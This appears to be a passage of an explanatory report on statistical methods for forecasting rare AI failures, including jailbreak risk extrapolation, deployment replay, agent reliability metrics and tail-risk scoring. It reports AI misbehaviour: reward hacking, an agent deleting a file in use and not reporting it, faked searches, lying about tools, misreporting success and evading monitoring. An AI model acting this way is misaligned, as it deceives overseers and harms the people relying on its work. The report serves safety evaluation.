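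In this invented example, the line passes through two scores instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. Among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Roughly one query in 100 therefore reaches 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. Increasing the number of queries tenfold shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third.

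| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 464 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

No query in the test had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, but the developer should expect the larger set to contain a query that gets one about once in 60 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the top probability in the test had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 1 in 3,000. Fitting ten scores reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

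### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each. For four Anthropic models, the researchers calculated the probability that each query would produce one specific harmful sentence. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

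The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and its average error was a factor of 50. A bell curve fitted to all the scores had an average error of a factor of 250. Using more test queries made the straight-line forecast more accurate. With 1,000 of them, its average error for 90,000 queries was a factor of 16.

The 72% figure doesn't show how wrong the other forecasts were. If those 72% were off by at most one order of magnitude and the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The average difference between forecast and outcome was still less than two percentage points, because most of the probabilities in this experiment were tiny.

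Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate the risk. The bell curve's shape depends largely on ordinary queries, which may be a poor guide to the worst ones.

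The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure, because a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. When no test query had reached 50% but a query in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

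### Real prompts that broke the straight line

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and later queries from the same automated generator, but real users' queries are more varied. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. They based their score on the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050 prompts.

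They say such errors arise mainly when the tail of the scores curves instead of following a straight line, or when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the others. To study the second problem, they gave a model a secret password and tried to extract it. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the milder prompts contained no information about the optimized ones, just as FourCastNet had learned too little from weak cyclones to forecast the strongest.

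Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large later set, then trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment and about threefold on the toxic prompts. A model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. In 8,064 longer replies per model, an original model leaked the password 388 times and its retrained version never did. This is evidence against that loophole, but developers would need a new check for each way of cheating the score.

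### Measuring a small probability with fewer samples

Extrapolation needs good estimates of the elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues first showed how often testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models, without any tricks to get round refusals. The table shows the share of requests for which the model's single most predictable reply was harmful, and the share for which at least one of 10,000 random replies was harmful.

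| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 replies to every query takes too much computation for routine use. The researchers therefore used *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a system that fails more often and corrects for the difference. They made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal activity in a direction that weakens refusals. They then weighted each harmful answer from the unsafe version by the original model's probability of writing that answer divided by the unsafe version's probability.

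Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version gives the same answers once in ten replies. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.001. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

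In the experiments, the method needed 10–20 times fewer replies than direct sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It also depends on an automated judge to recognise harm. If the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give, the estimate will usually be too low.

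The experiments also showed that the probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request is a poor guide to the probability for similar wordings. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, the most harmful wording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Some of this increase could be estimation error, since the researchers picked the highest of 25 estimates, but direct sampling supported the general finding. When they sampled 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Llama gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the most harmful ones.

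Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups. Their calculation also cannot forecast a query worse than any in the test. Combining their probabilities with Jones and colleagues' straight line might do that, if the trend stays linear.

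The choice of score can also change which method for estimating rare failures ranks best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for estimating how often very small language models produce a particular word, with true probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. At that scale, squared error, like the Brier score, barely penalizes an estimate of zero. Earlier work used a penalty that depends on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. This penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

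Parulekar and Liu's version gives an estimate of zero a finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their own estimation method often did best when the two errors were penalized about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might therefore prefer the older method, even though it scores worse when both errors are penalized equally.

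### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Extrapolation starts from a chosen behaviour and queries meant to provoke it, whereas OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) starts from ordinary use. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same checks on its real conversations to test the forecast.

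Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they publicly pre-registered forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the outcomes. They revised these forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had seen the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

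The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
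| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. Even if it had been 2,000 times too low, the median error across the 20 forecasts would still have been a factor of 1.5. The median also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Five of the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

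A very simple forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model, also gives a median error of about 1.5, and its worst miss is only about fivefold. Williams and colleagues had pre-registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this forecast on a score based on the likelihood of the observed counts, but the results did not support it.

The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes. It was more accurate than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. For large changes in all the tracked categories, including misaligned behaviour such as deception, the simulation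 was right 84% of the time.

These figures cover only the categories that turned out to change a lot. Nobody can identify those categories before release, and selecting them afterward leaves out false alarms, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Across all 27 comparisons on disallowed content, including those with small changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 (74%) and the existing tests in 16. The simulation still did better, but a developer deciding whether to release a model should expect accuracy closer to 74% than 92%.

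Much of the error seems fixable. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched those in real use. Some differed widely, so the replay system was not reproducing ChatGPT, especially its tools, accurately enough. They estimate that with a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

### Realistic tests, and failures nobody had listed

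A replayed conversation is also hard for a model to recognise as a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of conventional tests. This removes some of the doubt about whether a model behaves differently when tested, though similar recognition rates do not prove that it behaves the same way.

Researchers can also search the replies for misbehaviour they did not expect. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective analysis found that searching simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT over this period. Finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that such a search would find others.

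Replays are harder for agents, which run commands and change files, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave the imitating model a copy of the code as it had been at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

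### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers cannot normally see private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and used the failure rates to forecast those in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. WildChat contains little use of agents.

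Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 of the conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with results from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that provokes severe misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical. Ordinary conversations may therefore indicate how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that the rankings could match because common failures, such as poor refusals and invented facts, dominate Petri's average score. If so, a model could rank well on both measures and still have a rare, severe fault.

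### What each method assumes about future use

Both methods assume that future use will resemble the material in the test. Jones and colleagues' method requires later queries to come from the same source as the test queries. It also requires the highest scores to follow the straight line. Their experiments did not include attackers who learn from each refusal and change their approach. OpenAI's method assumes that people will talk to the new model much as they talked to the old one, but they may use a model with new abilities in new ways. The replay also covers only one reply, so it can miss problems that develop over several replies.

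Jones and colleagues forecast risks for sets of queries up to 1,000 times larger than their test sets. They suggest that the same line could extend to billions of queries, though nobody has checked it at that scale. OpenAI extrapolates less far from what it has counted, and the company says its forecasts cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled two billion messages a day, a failure at exactly that rate would occur 10,000 times daily.

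OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations most likely to contain failures, then correcting for the selection. Suppose all such failures occur in a known 1% of conversations. The failure rate within that group would be 1 in 100,000, so a replay of a million conversations from it would contain about ten failures. Dividing the observed rate by 100 would give the overall rate. This works only if developers already know which conversations are likely to contain failures, and Williams and colleagues point out that it could still miss risks created by a new model's abilities.

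The Claude break-ins were of that kind. A random sample of ordinary chats would almost certainly have contained nothing like the exercises that led to them, and a line fitted to ordinary queries would have given no basis for predicting the break-ins. OpenAI therefore says that red-teaming and targeted tests of rare, severe risks remain necessary.

Targeted tests can create a dangerous situation on purpose, but they give little information about how often it will arise in use. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search may find failures too rare to ever occur in use and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

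## Testing agents repeatedly and weighting failures by severity

Suppose a steady agent always fails the same 10% of the tasks in a test and completes the rest, while an erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any task each time it tries. If the tester runs each task once, both agents score about 90%. The tester can tell them apart by running each task several times, because only the erratic agent will complete a task on some runs and fail it on others.

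*Pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. τ-bench, a 2024 customer-service test for agents, uses it to measure consistency. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent's chance of success on a task is *p* and its attempts are independent, then for that task *pass^k* is *p*^*k* and *pass@k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

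| Agent | Success in one attempt | Success in all of 8 (pass^8) | Success in at least one of 8 (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |

Pass^8 matters most to a company that gives an agent the same job every day and doesn't check the results. On a randomly chosen job, the steady agent has a 90% chance of going eight days without a failure, and the erratic agent has a 43% chance. Users can also learn which jobs the steady agent can't do. But the erratic agent is better for a programmer who can test each attempt and run the agent again after a failure, because its second attempt usually works and the steady agent's never does.

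These two agents are the extremes. Any agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, and a value near 90% means its failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats repeatability as one part of reliability. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them.

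| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How much outcomes, actions and costs vary when the agent repeats a task |
| Robustness | How much success falls after tool faults, changes in data format or rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the breaches are |

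Outcome consistency on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Scores are also too high on average when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average 0.71, and an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

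Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that remained after they dropped 24 with errors. Over 24 months of releases, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

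Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Calibration improved noticeably, and most models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but many still did worse when the same instructions were worded differently. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

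The size of the overall improvement depends partly on the formula, which is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models already scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so those scores could not rise much. Consistency includes the order of an agent's actions, which matters to an auditor but may not matter to someone who only wants the right refund. The low consistency of outcomes is harder to dismiss, because it affects anyone who relies on an agent without checking it.

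### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could otherwise hide the harm behind good results elsewhere. Their separate safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This is still an average. One high-severity violation in 100 runs gives a score of 0.99, and so do four low-severity ones.

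Average severity alone can also mislead, because it can rise when an agent becomes safer. Suppose an agent commits nine low-severity violations and one high-severity one, with an average severity of 0.325. If the developer eliminates the nine low-severity violations, the average rises to 1.

Recent models broke the rules much less often on τ-bench, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. But running each of the 26 tasks five times gives only 130 runs per model, so the test would usually miss a violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

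A stricter approach is to set a safety minimum that good work elsewhere cannot offset. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes certifying a bank's agent only if it meets a safety minimum, however well it performs on average. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026), a test with 300 tasks, sets the score for a task to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action. But it then averages the scores over all tasks, so a forbidden action in one task lowers the average score by at most a third of a percentage point.

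Violations also have to be detected to count toward the harm rate. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to find them. Claw-Eval found 27 safety violations by combining fixed rules that checked the agents' actual commands with a language model for open-ended questions. A language model working alone missed 12 of the 27, even though it had the full transcripts and the grading code. Adding the server logs did not help. The sample is small, but it suggests that a harm rate can depend heavily on the grader.

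### Injected tool errors

Claw-Eval also shows how much the choice between pass@k and pass^k can matter. Ye and colleagues gave 14 models three attempts at each task. On 199 tasks involving office software or consultations with simulated clients, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 82.9% at least once. Sonnet passed 67.8% all three times, and Gemini passed 57.8%.

The team then made the agents' tools fail at random in the 161 office tasks, testing three models at failure rates from 0 to 60% per tool call. Most failures returned an error message, and the rest delayed the response by a few seconds. At the 60% rate, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed at least once in three attempts fell only from about 81% to 77%, while the share it completed all three times fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. Across the models, the share completed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage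 points, while the share completed at least once hardly changed.

Ye and colleagues conclude that faults damage consistency more than peak ability. Part of this difference comes from how the two are calculated. Peak ability is measured by pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three attempts, and consistency by pass^3, the chance that all three succeed. If an agent's chance of success on every task falls from 90% to 75%, pass@3 falls from 99.9% to 98.4%, while pass^3 falls from 73% to 42%. A buyer who saw only pass@3 would think the faults had done almost no damage.

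### One cheating rate for 25 scenarios

The published result of an agent safety test is usually a single rate. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

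| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be luck. But a rate of 4% could come from an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats every time in a single scenario and never in the other 24. If a user's work resembles that one scenario, the second agent will cheat constantly. If Gray Swan had left that scenario out, the agent's measured rate would have been zero. This may be partly why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide, at 1.2% to 7.8%.

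The rate also ignores severity. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. That counts as one cheating run, the same as a harmless trick to fool an automatic scorer. Anthropic pointed out that more capable models can do more damage when they go wrong. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar warning about cheating from the UK's AI Security Institute.

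A low failure rate may also not hold in other circumstances. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that the presence of other agents made a large difference, which a test of agents working alone would not reveal. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

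Repeated attempts also matter for safeguards against misuse, because one failure can be enough to cause harm. Gray Swan estimates that a single attack has a 1.4% chance of getting GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons. If 50 attacks each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed 51% of the time. However, real attackers' success rates vary widely. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model's safeguards, but about three-quarters of the 4,508 participants never succeeded.

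### Accuracy in the worst group

One way to find failures concentrated in one group of cases is to calculate accuracy for each group and report the lowest figure, the *worst-group accuracy*. For agents, the groups could be scenarios, types of customer or kinds of task.

Research on chest X-rays helped show why this matters. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for detecting pneumonia could tell which hospital an image came from, which helped it guess because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network that looked for collapsed lungs. Its score was 0.87, meaning it rated a random image with a collapsed lung as more suspicious than a random image without one 87% of the time. But most patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The score was 0.94 for patients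 with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who still needed a diagnosis. The data had no label for drains, so the researchers had to work out for themselves which patients had one.

Worst-group accuracy can change how models rank. The next table shows the share of Claw-Eval's image, video and coding tasks that each of three models passed in all three attempts.

| Model | Video (52 tasks) | Documents and images (22) | Code (27) | All 101 tasks | Worst group |
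|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 54.5% | 29.6% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.4% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 24.8% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.5% | 31.8% | 25.9% | 20.8% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.4 is best on average but has the lowest result for its worst group. This is weak evidence about video because the percentages correspond to six, eight and seven tasks.

Running each scenario only a few times also makes the worst one look worse than it is. Suppose an agent cheats in 4% of runs in every one of 25 scenarios, and a tester runs each scenario five times. There is a 99% chance that the agent will cheat at least once in the five runs of some scenario, giving that scenario a measured cheating rate of 20% or more. The tester should rerun the worst scenario before trusting its result.

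### The worst fraction of runs

Worst-group accuracy works only if someone has defined the right groups. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fixed fraction of runs, so it requires a loss for each run but no groups. Banks call this measure *expected shortfall*.

Suppose a clumsy agent and a dangerous agent are each run 1,000 times. The clumsy agent causes 100 losses of 1, and the dangerous agent causes a single loss of 100. Their other runs cause no loss.

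| Runs included in the average | Clumsy agent | Dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 10% (100 runs) | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1% (10 runs) | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.1% (1 run) | 1 | 100 |

The two agents have the same mean and the same CVaR over the worst 10%. Over the worst 1%, the dangerous agent is ten times as bad. A tester should therefore choose the fraction before seeing the results, or a developer could pick one that makes its agent look good.

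The estimates are noisy because they depend on so few runs. If the dangerous agent causes a loss of 100 once in 1,000 runs on average, a new test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such loss. The agent's estimated CVaR would then be zero, so it would look safer than the clumsy agent, whose estimate would almost always be 1. The test also has a 37% chance of containing exactly one such loss, which gives the correct value of 10, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives 20 or higher. In the τ-bench trial, with 130 runs per model, the worst 1% would be roughly one run.

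### Who sets the severity weights

To use CVaR, the tester also has to give every harm a number. If the tester had rated the dangerous agent's failure at 10 instead of 100, the two agents would have tied over the worst 1%, and the dangerous agent's mean would have been a tenth of the other's.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* shows how much the choice of severity weights matters. The site collects public reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model has sorted 3,580 of them by severity: 1,468 negligible, 1,373 minor, 618 significant and 121 severe. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the severe incidents account for 7% of the total harm. With weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, they account for 61%. Nobody has verified the reports, but even with better data, people could still disagree about which weights are right.

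Some researchers avoid weights by counting severe cases separately. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the evaluator Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%. Readers can weight these figures themselves, but someone still has to decide what counts as severe.

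### Scoring forecasts of the tail

A developer might forecast an agent's CVaR before release, and a regulator might want to score that forecast afterwards. But Gneiting noted that no scoring function guarantees that the true CVaR is the only forecast with the best expected score.

On routine tasks, an agent always causes a loss of 1, so its CVaR, the average loss over the worst half of runs, is 1. On risky tasks, it causes a loss of 2 a quarter of the time and no loss otherwise, so its CVaR is also 1. If it does equal numbers of both, an eighth of all runs have a loss of 2 and half have a loss of 1, so its CVaR is (2 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8) / (1/2) = 1.25. A suitable scoring function would make 1 the best forecast for each type of task. But a forecast's expected score on the mixture is the average of its expected scores on the two types, so 1 would also be the best forecast for the mixture, even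 though the mixture's CVaR is 1.25.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that a score can work if the forecaster also reports a *quantile*, the loss at which the worst fraction begins. Let *q* be the forecast quantile, *e* the forecast CVaR (which must be positive), *a* the fraction and *L* the actual loss. One suitable score, for which lower is better, is

log *e* + (*q* + max(*L* − *q*, 0)/*a*) / *e*

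The average of the part in brackets is smallest when *q* is the true quantile, and this minimum is the true CVaR. The expected score is then log *e* + CVaR/*e*, which is lowest when *e* equals the CVaR.

For the worst 1% of the dangerous agent's runs, the right forecast is *q* = 0 and *e* = 10, which has an expected score of 3.3. A developer who instead gives the clumsy agent's forecast, *q* = 1 and *e* = 1, has an expected score of 10.9. But in a test with no large loss, the right forecast scores 2.3 and the wrong one scores 1, so a regulator who relied on a single test of 1,000 runs would prefer the wrong forecast 37% of the time.
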